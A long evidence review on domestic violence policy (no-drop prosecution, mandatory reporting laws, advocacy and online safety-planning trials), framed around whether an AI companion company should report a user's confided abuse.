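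The model also predicts that some women will stop calling the police. Suppose that *m* is still 10 but *h* is only 5, and that a police visit would help a little, so *r* is 2. This woman wants the police to come tonight and her partner to be back next week. If she can drop the charges, calling is worth −3 and doing nothing is worth −5, so she calls. Under a no-drop policy, calling is worth −8, so she doesn't. Whether reports rise or fall depends on how many women resemble her and how many resemble the woman who wants to be bound. The model doesn't predict whether violence against women will rise or fall, because the policy makes prosecution more likely for some men but also removes the danger that a desperate partner will kill them.

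### Calls, arrests and deaths

To find out which effect is larger, Aizer and Dal Bó studied large Californian counties between 1990 and 2000. After prosecutors adopted a no-drop policy, emergency calls about domestic violence rose by 14% relative to counties whose policy had not changed. Arrests of men for domestic violence also rose, by 14% to 23% in the main estimates, depending on what else the economists adjusted for. They give a figure of 24% in their introduction.

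An increase in arrests alone would prove little about victims, since officers may arrest more readily when they know a prosecutor will pursue the case. The calls matter more, but the evidence on them is weaker. It comes from six counties, only three of which changed their policy during those years, and the result is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The figures also do not separate victims' calls from neighbours' calls.

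The data on deaths come from FBI records for 49 cities between 1976 and 1996. In the main estimates, the number of men killed by their partners fell by 21% to 23% after a city adopted a no-drop policy, or by about one and a half deaths a year in an average city. The drop was larger among men aged 35 and over, which fits the idea that women need years to learn that they will keep going back. But going by the standard errors, none of these main estimates is statistically significant at the 5% level either. The plausible range for the largest runs from a 41% fall to no change.

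Neither the number of women killed nor the number admitted to hospital after an assault changed significantly, but this does not show that the policy made no difference to women. The estimate for women killed is a 12% fall, with a plausible range from a 30% fall to an 11% rise. For hospital admissions, the estimate changes from a 12% fall to a 5% rise when the economists exclude Los Angeles and San Diego, where their policy data were least accurate.

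The main threat to a study like this is that other things were changing when cities adopted no-drop policies. Nationally, killings of men by their partners fell from about 1,400 a year to under 500 over the same two decades, so almost any policy from those years could appear to have saved men's lives. Aizer and Dal Bó allowed each city its own trend, adjusted for shelters, hotlines and arrest policies, and found no comparable fall in other homicides. When they assigned imaginary no-drop policies to cities at random, repeating this a thousand times, the effect disappeared. These checks make a coincidence less likely, but cities that adopted no-drop policies may also have changed in ways that nobody recorded.

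The data can't show why people called. Aizer and Dal Bó did not interview victims, and calls would also rise if women thought the courts had started to take them seriously, or expected their partners to stop pressing them to drop charges. The economists reject the last explanation because less pressure should mean less violence against women, and they found no such reduction. But their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a fairly large one.

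A rule can bind a woman in the way she wants only if she knows about it before she calls. A woman who dials the emergency number in a no-drop city may be choosing to hand the matter over. Dana made no such choice when she confided in a chatbot. If the company passed on her words under a policy she had never heard of, it would override her without having given her the chance to commit herself in advance. Announcing the policy would give her that chance, but it could also silence users who, like the woman in the last example, want immediate help but not everything that follows. There is also an ethical question about whether people should be able to bind their later selves in this way.

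### The Indianapolis experiment

In Indianapolis, a lottery determined which victims could drop charges. Ford and Regoli studied men charged with misdemeanour assault on a female partner between June 1986 and August 1987. Their *Indianapolis Domestic Violence Prosecution Experiment, Final Report* (1993) describes two parallel experiments, one with 198 men arrested at the scene and one with 480 men whose partners had sworn a complaint at the prosecutor's office.

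In both trials, a lottery chose which of three policies to recommend for each case, none of which let the victim drop the charges. Prosecutors could suspend the case while the man attended counselling, seek a conviction with counselling as a condition of probation, or seek an ordinary sentence such as a fine, probation or jail. Only women who had brought their own complaints could be assigned to a fourth policy, which let them drop the charges. The lottery also decided whether these women's cases began with a summons telling the man to come to court or a warrant for his arrest.

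The researchers followed each couple for six months after the court case ended, using interviews with victims and offenders as well as official records. Counselling protected women no better than ordinary sentencing. When police arrested the man on a warrant and his partner was free to drop the charges, she was significantly more likely to be safe from further violence. O'Sullivan and colleagues, summarising an earlier report by Ford and Regoli, describe a broader benefit, with less violence both before trial and after conviction when victims were allowed to drop charges.

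This result is a problem for supporters of no-drop policies because it comes from random assignment and includes victims' own reports. But the experiment combined two ways of starting a case with four ways of handling it, so if the 480 cases were divided evenly among the eight combinations, only about 60 women were in the one that did best. With eight combinations to compare, one may well look good by chance. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment.

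A common objection to letting women drop charges is that those who drop them come to harm. Aizer and Dal Bó cite older studies, including one by Ford and Regoli, as evidence that women who drop charges are four times as likely to suffer later violence as women who don't. But dropping charges may not be the cause, because the women who choose to do so may already be at greater risk. A woman with an especially frightening partner may be more likely both to give in to him and to be hurt again, whatever the prosecutor does. Others may drop the case because they are going back to live with their partners, which exposes them to more violence than living apart would.

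The Indianapolis lottery avoids this problem because it assigned some women permission to drop charges and left the decision to them. In an invented example, 50 of 100 women with permission drop charges, and 20 of those 50 are assaulted again, compared with 5 of the 50 who continue. Among 100 similar women without permission, 35 are assaulted again. The women who drop charges are four times as likely to be assaulted again as those who continue, yet the group with permission is safer overall, with 25 women assaulted again compared with 35. The fourfold difference and the Indianapolis result can therefore both be right.

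One possible reason the freedom to drop the case helped only when combined with a warrant is that it gave the woman a threat her partner believed. Once officers had come for him, he knew that the case was serious and that she could end it, so he had a reason to behave. A summons in the post would frighten him less, and under a no-drop policy she could not offer to end the case in return for good behaviour. This is a guess, but it fits the idea that choice protects a victim when someone with real power backs it.

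### Two counties and two boroughs

Two later studies compared whole prosecutors' offices, with different results. Finn interviewed 170 women in two neighbouring Georgia counties near Atlanta. Gwinnett County had a no-drop policy, while prosecutors in DeKalb County generally wanted the victim's agreement. Finn found that women in Gwinnett were significantly more likely to report new physical violence and psychological aggression in the six months after their cases ended. The policy essay *Evidence‐Based Prosecution* gives the ratio for psychological aggression as 3.76. This figure comes from a logistic regression, so it is probably an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in risk when the outcome is common.

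Coercion doesn't easily explain the greater violence under the no-drop policy. In an earlier report on the same women, *The Effects of Victims' Experiences with Prosecutors on Victim Empowerment*, Finn (2003) found that prosecutors in the two counties were equally likely to use coercion. Across both counties, about 12% of the women were ordered to testify because they wouldn't do so willingly, and about 11% were threatened with arrest. DeKalb prosecutors did let women withdraw their complaints more often, though they often continued the case anyway. The women allowed to withdraw were the only ones whose confidence in fair treatment by the court did not decline. But neither that confidence nor the severity of the man's punishment predicted whether the violence resumed, so it isn't clear how the no-drop policy would have caused more violence. With only one county under each policy, the cause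 could as easily be differences in the local police, the shelters or the kind of couple who lived there.

O'Sullivan and colleagues compared two boroughs of New York City, which share a police force and state laws but elect separate district attorneys. In the Bronx, prosecutors asked the victim to come in and sign a complaint within 24 hours of the arrest. If she refused or couldn't be found, they usually declined the case, unless the man had a significant history of abuse. Brooklyn prosecutors filed almost every case. The court then ordered the man to stay away from the victim while the case was open, usually about three months. Most cases without her support then failed.

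The researchers compared 272 cases that the Bronx had declined with 211 that Brooklyn had filed but the Bronx would probably have declined. They adjusted for differences in the men's records, the charges and the victims' injuries. Only 5% of the Brooklyn cases ended in a conviction. Within six months, police had re-arrested 21% of the Brooklyn men and 28% of the Bronx men, a difference that could be due to chance. For assault, menacing and harassment, the usual charges in domestic cases, the re-arrest rates were 12% and 11%.

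Re-arrests are a poor measure of safety, since they miss any assault that nobody reports. The team had planned to ask victims directly, in 600 cases per borough, but it could reach only 10–15% of them and interviewed 35 instead. Most of these women favoured Brooklyn's policy. Many wanted the court order, and many wanted more than a day to decide. Some were glad that prosecutors had dropped the charges but thought it would have been better if they hadn't. One Bronx mother opposed prosecution because her husband's money and support allowed her to stay at home with their disabled son.

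O'Sullivan and colleagues describe a Milwaukee prosecutor who stopped requiring the victim's cooperation and began pursuing any case with enough evidence. Victims became less satisfied, and fewer felt the court had made them safer. Convictions fell by 25%, because he had no extra money for trials. Yet men he prosecuted were re-arrested less often than men whose cases he declined. An earlier comparison of the Bronx and Brooklyn had found no such difference.

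### A lever for him or a shield for her

The strongest evidence that abusers can exploit a victim's power to choose comes from the reasons victims give for refusing. *Family violence and the pro-arrest policy* (Carswell, 2006), a review for New Zealand's Ministry of Justice, found that only about half of victims wanted an arrest and that fear of retaliation was a major reason for not wanting one. When a woman refuses out of fear, her refusal reflects her partner's wishes at least as much as her own. But other women in the studies reviewed did not want their partner to have a criminal record, and hoped the police would remove him, warn him or get him help.

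Some women are also grateful afterwards. Nearly half of the survivors whom Smith and colleagues studied had at first opposed prosecution, and many in the study later thought it had been a good thing. One woman who had taken back her story said that the case went ahead anyway and that she was "so glad". But those who never objected may account for much of this approval, and the women most damaged by a prosecution may be the hardest to find for an interview. Gratitude is evidence that overriding a victim's refusal can be right for her, but it doesn't help a prosecutor decide which refusals to override.

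The Californian calls also support no-drop policies, if women called because their partners could no longer make them back down. So does the lower re-arrest rate in Milwaukee, although prosecutors' reasons for declining cases may themselves predict re-arrest. But the Georgia interviews suggest that women were safer when prosecutors deferred to them, and the Indianapolis experiment suggests this more convincingly because it assigned the freedom to drop charges at random. No study has shown that no-drop policies reduce violence against the women whose wishes they override, so the burden of proof is on anyone who would override a refusal for the victim's safety. The evidence is too limited, though, to show that overriding generally makes things worse.

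O'Sullivan and colleagues recommend that prosecutors file the case at once, so that the victim gets a protective order, and then take a few weeks to decide with her whether to continue. This would protect a frightened woman while she thinks, and leave the final decision open for one who has good reasons to refuse. It would be more useful to a woman who wanted the police involved than to one who didn't.

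Dana is more like the women in the smaller Indianapolis trial, whose partners police had arrested at the scene. These women had not gone to the prosecutor's office or sworn a complaint, and some may never have wanted a case. Ford and Regoli's random assignment gave none of them the option to drop the charges, so the best evidence that choice protects victims comes only from women who had already decided to ask for help.

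## What happens when professionals must report the abuse that patients confide?

Patients often tell doctors, nurses and therapists about abuse in confidence, much as Dana told her chatbot. In many places, the law requires the professional to report it anyway. Research on these laws has examined what happened after a report and who kept quiet for fear of one.

### When the duty applies

*Mandatory Reporting of Domestic Violence* (Jordan and Pritchard, 2018) describes four kinds of reporting law in American states, covering injuries linked to crimes or certain weapons, abuse of children, abuse of vulnerable adults, and domestic violence. Several can apply to the same patient. *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2013 survey of state laws, which found that most states required health workers to report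 injuries from partner violence and that only four of those states let the patient refuse.

| Place | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Who receives the report | Can the victim refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Health practitioners | Treating an injury they suspect came from abuse | Local police | No |
| Kentucky until 2017 | Anyone | Reasonable cause to suspect abuse by a spouse | A state welfare agency, which could tell the police | No, but she could refuse the agency's services |
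| Kentucky since 2017 | Professionals, including doctors, therapists, teachers and clergy | The victim's request | Police | Yes |
| Norway | Anyone | Believing that severe or persistent violence will most likely occur | Police, unless the person can avert the violence in another way | No |

The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to domestic relations* now requires a professional who suspects abuse to give the victim information about local services and protective orders. If she asks for a police report, the professional must make one after discussing it with her. Professionals must still report abuse of children and of adults who can't protect themselves. Advocates had objected to the way the old system contacted victims. The Center for Women and Families' *June 29 big changes come with HB309* explains that an abuser who intercepted the agency's letter or phone call might conclude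 that his partner had exposed him and attack her. A follow-up email from an AI company would put Dana at the same risk.

California has tried to make a similar change. A 2023 bill would have replaced most reports about domestic violence with counselling and a referral, but it died in the state Senate. A second bill kept the duty for life-threatening injuries. It passed the Assembly in May 2024 with 42 votes, one more than it needed, and the three doctors in the chamber disagreed, according to CalMatters (2024). One of them, Jasmeet Bains, voted no because she believes doctors' reports regularly stop abuse. The old duty seems to have survived, since *Mandatory Reporting of Intimate Partner Violence* (Vølstad, Douglas and Vatnar, 2025) still describes it as California's law, although the paper's description of Kentucky's law is out of date.

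San Diego County District Attorney Summer Stephan opposed the 2023 bill, arguing that mandatory reporting protects a victim even when her abuser is standing in the hospital lobby, demanding that she lie about her injuries. Supporters of mandatory arrest made much the same argument, and it has a similar weakness here. The protection depends on the abuser letting her go to the hospital, and if he knows the law, he has a reason to keep her at home.

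Duties to report abuse are common outside the United States but far from universal. The WHO Regional Office for Europe's *Care, courage, change* (2025), which covers 53 countries, found that 32% require health professionals to report even against an adult survivor's wishes.

California's duty to report applies when a health worker is treating an injury, so a doctor may have nothing to report if a patient only mentions that she was choked in the past. Kentucky's old law could apply even if a person only described abuse, and Norway's still can. This makes them the closest models for a company that would act on what Dana typed.

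### The hotline survey

In spring 2015, Lippy and colleagues surveyed people waiting to chat with an advocate at the US National Domestic Violence Hotline. About 40% of those invited took part. The analysis covers 2,462 adults seeking help for themselves, 88% of them women.

Of these survivors, 35% had at some point not asked someone for help because they feared that the law would require that person to report them. They most often avoided relatives or friends (29% of those who gave details), then medical and mental health workers (27.5%). Most friends have no duty to report partner violence. Eighteen states do require every adult to report suspected child abuse, which may explain some of the fear, but Lippy and colleagues suspect that many people misunderstand the law. If so, even when an AI company rarely reports, users who would never meet its threshold for reporting may still keep quiet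 because they don't know where the threshold is.

Many of the survivors counted in the 35% figure presumably confided in someone else. Of the 718 people who answered the follow-up questions, 19.4% (about 139 people, or 6% of the whole sample) said they had turned to no one at all. Their most common fear about the authorities was that the police would arrest their partner. One person wrote that "he would go to jail and get out and kill me". Others feared losing their children, their income or their home.

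A conscientious therapist who must report abuse will say so before the patient says too much. In the survey, 15% of survivors had received such a warning from someone, and 61% of those changed what they shared. Asked how, about a third of this group described leaving things out or misrepresenting what had happened, and 23% had stopped seeking help, either from the person who warned them or altogether. Only 2.5% said the warning had led them to tell everything so that a report would be made. Warning people is still more honest than surprising them, but it can discourage them from speaking openly or seeking help, and a chatbot that announced a reporting policy would probably have the same effect.

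In the sample, 8.2%, or about 200 people, said that someone they had asked for help had reported what they said to an official or authority figure. Of these, 51% said the report made things much worse and 12% a little worse. About 20% saw no difference, and 17% said things improved, including 2% who said they became much better. Some described partners who became more violent after the police came. One mother lost her children and faced a charge of "allowing domestic violence to happen to me".

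Californian reformers have used these results carelessly. The California Senate Public Safety Committee quotes a bill's author as saying that mandatory reporting made things worse or did not improve them for 83.3% of domestic violence survivors. That figure covers only the 8.2% whose disclosures had been reported, and a fifth of those survivors saw no change.

Even among those 200 people, the results are hard to interpret. Survivors whom an earlier report had rescued had little reason to be waiting for a hotline chat in 2015, so the survey may have missed them. The survey also asked whether anyone had reported what the survivor shared, but not whether the law required the report or whether the survivor had agreed to it. Some reports may have come from relatives who had no legal duty to report. That makes the answers weaker evidence about mandatory reporting laws, though arguably no less relevant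 to a company that chooses to report. Lippy and colleagues also openly state their view that state surveillance has been used to control marginalised communities.

### Happier results in Norway and Kentucky

Vølstad and colleagues found almost the opposite. They recruited 86 victims through Norwegian shelters, police districts and treatment centres. Service providers had used the reporting duty for 39 of them. Of these 39, 64% agreed that they were better off overall, while 13% disagreed. Some said the violence had stopped, or that they had received a restraining order or a personal attack alarm. Many also described problems such as continued threats or safety measures that disrupted daily life, and 42% agreed that the report had had negative consequences for them. Still, most said it had not damaged their trust in the person who made it.

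The paper also describes an earlier Kentucky study, under the old law, in which 18 of 24 participants said they were better off after a report and only one said she was worse off.

The Norwegian result provides little evidence about overriding a refusal. Of the 39 victims, 21 had experienced only reports they agreed to, 12 had experienced reports both with and without their consent, and six had experienced only reports made without it. The researchers didn't publish separate outcomes for those six, who would be too few to settle much anyway.

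The two samples also differed in timing. The Americans were looking for help on the day they took part. Nearly all the Norwegians had left the abusive relationship, on average more than two years earlier, and were in touch with services, so the study probably missed women whom a report had driven away from shelters. The response to the report may also matter. In Norway, 69% said that whoever received the report followed up thoroughly. Several of the Americans described officers who came to the door and did nothing, or a partner who was home again the next day. An AI company that reports abuse can't control which of these responses its user will get.

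The law also did not work quite as written. Norway's duty applies to severe or persistent violence, but the severity of the violence a victim had suffered did not predict whether anyone had reported it. Victims who had themselves been severely psychologically aggressive towards their partner were more likely to have had their case reported. With 86 people, this may be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that professionals reliably identify the most dangerous cases.

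### Victims who support the laws

Many victims favour mandatory reporting, though its critics tend to mention this only briefly. Women in earlier surveys said that a report would bring help without their having to ask for it, make them feel less alone and less to blame, and show their partner that abuse is serious. WHO's *Responding to intimate partner violence and sexual violence against women* (2013) reviewed such studies and concluded that there seemed to be about as many supporters as opponents, but that abused women in particular appeared to oppose reporting, especially to the police. A newer review of 25 studies, *Mandatory Reporting of Intimate Partner Violence: A Mixed Methods Systematic Review*, found instead that victims were generally supportive, and that a substantial number of the studies had presented the views of subgroups who opposed reporting as their main finding. It rated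 the risk of bias in this research as moderate to high.

Jordan and Pritchard's survey of 388 women who had used Kentucky's domestic violence shelters may explain part of the disagreement. Only a small share opposed mandatory reporting outright, but 64% said they would have been less likely to go to a doctor or nurse if they had known about the duty. The figure was 60% for a therapist or counsellor and 39% for domestic violence programmes. These answers are hypothetical, but they are consistent with supporting the law while avoiding the people who must follow it. The title of Coulter and Chez's 1997 study, *Domestic violence victims support mandatory reporting: For others*, suggests a similar pattern.

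Patients describe the same fear in hospitals and clinics. In *Fears of disclosure and misconceptions regarding domestic violence reporting amongst patients*, a study of two American emergency departments, the most common barrier to seeking care was fear that the doctor would tell the police. The patients were speaking about abused people they knew, so this evidence is partly second-hand. Hargrave and colleagues interviewed 45 women in San Francisco's health system whose partners had abused them in the past year. According to the summary of these interviews in *Person-centered, trauma-informed care and support for resilience after intimate partner violence*, long and trusting relationships with a provider helped women disclose violence, and fear of mandatory reporting was among the barriers to getting help.

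No one has randomly assigned some clinics to report abuse and others not to. Only two of the 23 studies that WHO reviewed tried to quantify the effects of reporting laws. One found that the law made no significant difference to how often police went to medical facilities about partner violence. The other found, in the records of 36 abused patients, that staff consistently notified the police but referred only one in four patients to a shelter, hotline or similar service. One possible explanation is that busy doctors feel their job is done once they have filed the required form.

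WHO recommends against making health workers report partner violence to the police. It says they should offer to report it if the woman wants this and knows her rights. WHO makes an exception for life-threatening incidents and child maltreatment, which health workers must report where the law requires it. However, it doubts that reporting is useful where no working system exists to act on reports. A chatbot used worldwide would have users in many such places. These recommendations still stand, although WHO announced in January 2026 that it was updating the guidelines (*Call for input from victim-survivors of violence against women*).

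WHO rates its recommendation against mandatory reporting as "strong" but the evidence behind it as "very low" in quality. Vølstad and colleagues object that the systematic review found no empirical support for the recommendation. But WHO's main reason is that mandatory reporting can impinge on a woman's autonomy and decision-making, and a survey can't refute that, because even if 70% of victims supported a reporting law, it would override the other 30%. Without the law, its supporters could get most of what they want by asking for a report, but they couldn't tell an angry partner that the doctor had no choice. For some women that is a real loss, and it is the best argument for a duty to report regardless of the patient's wishes.

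### The people who stop talking

A reporting rule affects what happens to patients who disclose abuse, but it also discourages some from disclosing it. Because of this chilling effect, counting only the reported cases will overstate the rule's benefit.

This example uses invented numbers. At a clinic that keeps confidences, 400 abused women a year tell a nurse about the abuse, and the nurse helps each of them plan for her safety. Over the next year, 40% are assaulted again. The clinic must then start reporting abuse to the police, and 140 of the 400 decide to say nothing. Reporting helps the other 260 a little, but the 140 lose the nurse's help with safety planning, and their risk of another assault rises to 60%.

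| | Confidential clinic | Clinic that must report |
|---|---|---|
| Women who confide | 400 | 260 |
| Of these, assaulted again | 160 (40%) | 91 (35%) |
| Women who stay silent | 0 | 140 |
| Of these, assaulted again | – | 84 (60%) |
| Total assaulted again | 160 | 175 |

Fifteen more women have been assaulted, although the clinic's records show a success because the rate among women known to the nurse has fallen from 40% to 35%. In general, the rule reduces violence only if (1 − *d*) × *g* is greater than *d* × *l*, where *d* is the share of women who stop confiding, *g* is the fall in risk for those who still confide, and *l* is the rise in risk for those who don't. Here *g* is 5 percentage points and *l* is 20, so the rule does more harm than good if more than a fifth of the women stop confiding, but it would be worth having if only a tenth did.

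The records could show the same improvement even if reporting did nothing. Suppose the 140 women who stop confiding had the most frightening partners and faced a 50% risk all along, while the other 260 faced a 35% risk. The average risk for all 400 is about 40%. When the first group disappears from the records, the recorded rate drops to 35%, although nobody is safer.

Nobody knows the values of *d*, *g* and *l*. The surveys suggest that *d* is not small, but they measure what people remember or predict. Some women would also come forward because a report would relieve them of the decision. *When Women Tell* offers indirect evidence from women in domestic violence shelters, among whom those who supported mandatory arrest were more likely to have notified the police of the abuse. The paper suggests that the policy may discourage its opponents from calling, without reducing violence. But women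 who distrust the police might both oppose the policy and avoid calling whatever the law was, so the pattern doesn't prove that the policy deterred them.

The same problem affects the Norwegian study, which has no way of counting victims who heard about the duty and stayed away.

An AI company would find it even harder than a clinic to detect that people had stopped disclosing abuse. A clinic might notice that fewer patients were coming, but a user who has heard that her companion app reports abuse can go on chatting every evening about work and television. The company will see an active user with no sign of trouble at home.

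### What an advocate can promise

Victim advocates in the United States, who help people plan for safety, find shelter and deal with the courts, work under confidentiality rules instead. Under the Violence Against Women Act, advocates at domestic violence resource centres can't even confirm that they know a person without her clear consent, according to Next Step's *Considerations of using AI chatbots for Domestic Violence Support*. Kentucky law also makes the identity of a domestic violence programme's clients confidential, with exceptions set by law.

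These protections have gaps. Some states require advocates to report child abuse, and not all advocates work under the same rules. One survivor in the hotline survey thought what she told a "victims' advocate" was confidential, until the advocate passed some of it to the district attorney. She had wanted help for her partner rather than the long prison term the prosecutor was seeking, and she didn't trust anyone in that position again.

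The advocates' rule doesn't apply to a general chatbot. Next Step warns that courts have ordered chatbot companies to keep conversations that users had deleted, and that these can become evidence. A company can promise confidentiality in its privacy policy, but that protects Dana less than a legal duty to get her consent before confirming that it has ever heard of her. If she asks her companion whether what she says will stay between them, it shouldn't promise the confidentiality that an advocate could.

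## How well does help that leaves the decision to the victim work?

A company that tells nobody about the choking can still help Dana. Its companion can plan for her safety with her, explain how a protective order works or offer to find her an advocate, and she can refuse any of these. An override should therefore be compared with the best help she would accept. If voluntary help makes women much safer, an override would add little. The case for overriding is stronger if voluntary help achieves nothing, but an override would still have to make them safer.

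Researchers have tested voluntary help in more randomised trials than they have arrest.

### Ten weeks with an advocate

The best-known success is the Community Advocacy Project, which recruited women from a shelter programme in the American Midwest. Each woman worked one to one with an advocate, a student at a nearby university who was taking a two-semester course in community psychology, according to *Using Longitudinal Data to Understand the Trajectory of Intimate Violence Over Time*. According to VAWnet, an online library on violence against women, the advocates worked six to eight hours a week for ten weeks, helping the women get what they needed from their communities to reduce the risk of more violence.

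Sullivan and Bybee (1999), in *Reducing violence using community-based advocacy for women with abusive partners*, randomly assigned 278 women to this programme or a control group. They interviewed the women six times over two years and kept in touch with an average of 95% of them, far more than most studies in this field. More than twice as many women with advocates as in the control group went the two years without any violence. The women with advocates also reported a better quality of life, more social support and less trouble getting help from local services. Bybee and Sullivan (2002), in *Process Through Which an Advocacy Intervention Resulted in Positive Change*, found that the lasting benefits came from the short-term changes the programme was designed to produce.

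An earlier trial of the same approach, with 141 women, had a less clear result. *A systematic review of intimate partner violence interventions* reports that 40% of the women with advocates suffered physical abuse after leaving the shelter, compared with 51% of the others. This difference could be due to chance, but even a real effect of eleven percentage points would usually not be statistically significant in a trial of that size.

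Other advocacy programmes have a weaker record. In 2015 Rivas and colleagues reviewed 13 trials with 2,141 participants for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The trials measured such different things that the reviewers could combine only a few of them, and the combined results showed no effect on most measures of violence. According to *Intimate Partner Violence and Electronic Health Interventions*, the reviewers judged none of the trials to be of good quality and were uncertain how much advocacy helps. The number of hours of advocacy may explain some of the differences in results. A later review found that at least twelve hours appeared to reduce physical abuse of women leaving a shelter, while shorter programmes did not.

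*Longitudinal effectiveness of a woman-led, nurse delivered health promotion intervention for women* (Ford-Gilboe, Varcoe and colleagues, 2024) tested another intensive programme. Nurses visited women every week or two for about six months. Each woman decided what to work on, and the nurses were trained to support her decisions, including a decision to stay with her partner. Women in the control group received a document about local services. Average abuse scores, on a scale from 0 to 80, fell over eighteen months from 20.8 to 7.8 among the women offered visits and from 20.4 to 13.7 in the control group. The difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect.

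The women knew which group they were in and reported the abuse themselves, so gratitude to a nurse might have affected some answers. But 40 of the 175 women offered visits never had one, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. When the visits ended, the difference in abuse between the groups was too small to rule out chance, and it became clear only a year later.

Dana would not have qualified for this trial, which was open only to women who had left their partner or were planning to. Another 163 applicants were ineligible because they had not left and were not planning to. Four in five participants no longer lived with the man who had abused them. The women in the Community Advocacy Project had just left a shelter. So the best results for voluntary help come from women who had already taken steps that Dana says she won't take.

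### Asking about abuse in clinics

Most victims never go to a shelter. In a New Zealand survey, 69% of women whose partners had physically or sexually abused them had never told any formal service. Many clinics therefore screen for abuse by asking a few standard questions of patients who show no sign of it. An AI system could easily do the same, so it matters whether finding abuse this way makes anyone safer.

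The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises American clinicians, reviewed three trials that compared screening with no screening among 3,759 women in *Intimate Partner Violence and Caregiver Abuse of Older or Vulnerable Adults* (2025). Women who screened positive received brief education and information about where to get help. Screening did not reduce violence or improve the women's quality of life or mental health. Researchers in two of the trials looked for harm from the questions and found none.

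The task force nevertheless recommends screening women of reproductive age, because it found that more intensive help after screening can work. Its evidence comes from three trials with pregnant women and new mothers. Two provided home visits over one to two years. In one, women who received visits suffered 7.5 incidents of violence a year, compared with 9.6 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other, scores on a scale of violence fell by 41 points with visits and 36 without. The third trial offered an average of nearly five counselling sessions, which also dealt with problems such as depression and smoking. Among the 306 women in that trial who had reported partner violence, counselling roughly halved the odds of further violence. Two of the counselled women in this group had very premature babies, compared with nine of the others.

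All of these trials were limited to pregnant women and new mothers, and brief counselling generally failed both with them and with other women. So the recommendation applies to many women for whom no trial has shown that screening followed by help reduces violence. This evidence also gives AI companies a reason for caution, because a chatbot that recognises abuse and replies with a hotline number is doing much what the clinics did in the three unsuccessful screening trials. Giving out the number may save a particular woman, but it is unlikely to reduce violence by much overall.

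### Visits after a police call

In second responder programmes, a team that often pairs a police officer with an advocate visits the victim's home after police have dealt with a domestic incident, to explain the victim's options and the services available. In *Effects of Second Responder Programs on Repeat Incidents of Family Abuse*, Petersen, Davis and colleagues (2022) reviewed 15 studies of these visits. Victims made more use of services, but the visits had no significant effect on repeat abuse.

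The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, drew a similar conclusion from the 2008 edition of this review. It found that the visits led to slightly more reports to the police without changing how often victims were abused again. The visits may have made victims more willing to call the police, in which case the extra reports would have looked like more violence to researchers who relied on police records alone.

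There is some evidence that approaching victims works better than leaving them to make the first move. National Elf Service's *Community based outreach may reduce mental health problems in women* describes a trial in which advocates contacted some women after a police report, while others received only a referral. The women who were contacted were less distressed, more ready to leave and more likely to find the services helpful. The trial was flawed because the researchers who measured the results knew which women had received outreach. Still, a companion could apply the idea without overriding Dana's wishes, by asking whether she would like to go through her options now instead of just giving her a phone number. Unlike the women in the trial, Dana would be deciding before any police report.

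### Planning for someone who stays

WHO teaches health workers to respond to a disclosure in five steps, whose initials spell LIVES: listen, inquire, validate, enhance safety, support. With Dana, listening means letting her describe the choking at her own pace. Inquiring means asking what she needs and what worries her, which may be the rent. Validating means telling her that she is believed and that the violence is not her fault. Enhancing safety means finding out whether she is in danger now and planning for the next time he becomes violent. Supporting means connecting her with services or people she trusts, if she wants that.

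None of these steps requires Dana to leave. *Trauma- and Violence-Informed Care* notes that reviews of this field favour help that doesn't assume leaving is safer or that every woman wants to leave. But LIVES requires more than sympathetic listening, because a helper who wants to enhance Dana's safety has to ask when the choking happened, even if she would rather talk about something else.

A safety plan turns this into practical steps. The American app myPlan immediately suggests calling an advocate, packing a bag for a quick escape, and hiding money and important papers, according to *A technology-based intervention to improve safety, mental health and empowerment outcomes*. Other steps suit a woman who means to stay. *Adapting the myPlan safety app to respond to intimate partner violence* lists leaving the house for a while to get some space from her partner, agreeing with others on an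 emergency signal, and planning how to keep the children safe. Researchers testing a version for students planned to ask whether users had chosen a safe place to go if their partner became dangerous, according to *A safety app to respond to dating violence for college women*.

Each of these steps can go wrong. If Dana's partner finds a packed bag in the wardrobe, he may conclude that she is leaving him. An emergency signal works only if someone else knows what it means, and Dana wants nobody to know. She could start with what she can do alone, such as deciding which door she would leave by and where she would go at two in the morning. The plan is also dangerous if it is on her phone, which her partner checks. myPlan has users set a four-digit code and warns them not to use the app on a device their partner can get into, which rules out Dana's phone. A companion that helps her plan should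 first ask who else can read the conversation, and may do better to give her a few steps to remember than a document to save.

### Online safety decision aids

The tested tools most similar to an AI assistant are websites that help a woman make her own safety plan. Researchers in the United States built the first, IRIS, and later developed it into myPlan. Teams in New Zealand, Australia and Canada then adapted it.

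These aids have three main parts. The user first compares five priorities in pairs, such as her safety against her feelings for her partner, or having resources against her children's wellbeing, and the program calculates which matters most to her. She then completes the Danger Assessment, a set of questions about the risk of severe or lethal violence, and immediately sees how high her risk is. Finally, the program uses her answers to create a plan with steps and local services that fit her situation.

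Each trial compared the tailored aid with a simpler website. One outcome was decisional conflict, or how uncertain, uninformed or unsupported a person feels about a decision.

| Trial | Women | Control group | Decisional conflict | Safety behaviour | Violence or control | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, United States | 725 | Usual online safety information | Fell more after one use; no difference at 6 or 12 months | Share of steps that women found helpful rose 12%, against 9% | No difference | No difference |
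| isafe, New Zealand | 412 | Standard emergency plan and list of services | No difference | No difference | No difference overall; less violence among Māori women | No difference overall |
| I-DECIDE, Australia | 422 | Five-minute website with an emergency plan | Not an outcome | No difference in helpful actions | No difference | No difference in depression |
| iCAN Plan 4 Safety, Canada | 462 | Short version without tailoring | Fell equally in both groups | No difference in how helpful women found them | No difference in coercive control | No difference in depression or trauma symptoms |

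The tailored aid did not reduce violence or improve mental health across the whole sample in any of the four trials. The American aid did change some decisions. After a year, 63% of the women who had used it had left their partner, compared with 53% of the control group. Whether that is a success depends on what happened to the women next, and violence had not fallen any further in the aid group than in the control group.

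*Efficacy of a Web-Based Safety Decision Aid for Women* (Koziol-McLain, Vandal and colleagues, 2018) reports the New Zealand trial. After a year, the women with the tailored aid scored 2.5 points lower than the women without it on a violence scale that runs from 46 to 196. The plausible range for the difference is from 8 points lower to 3 points higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of about 11 points, so the result is good evidence against a large average benefit.

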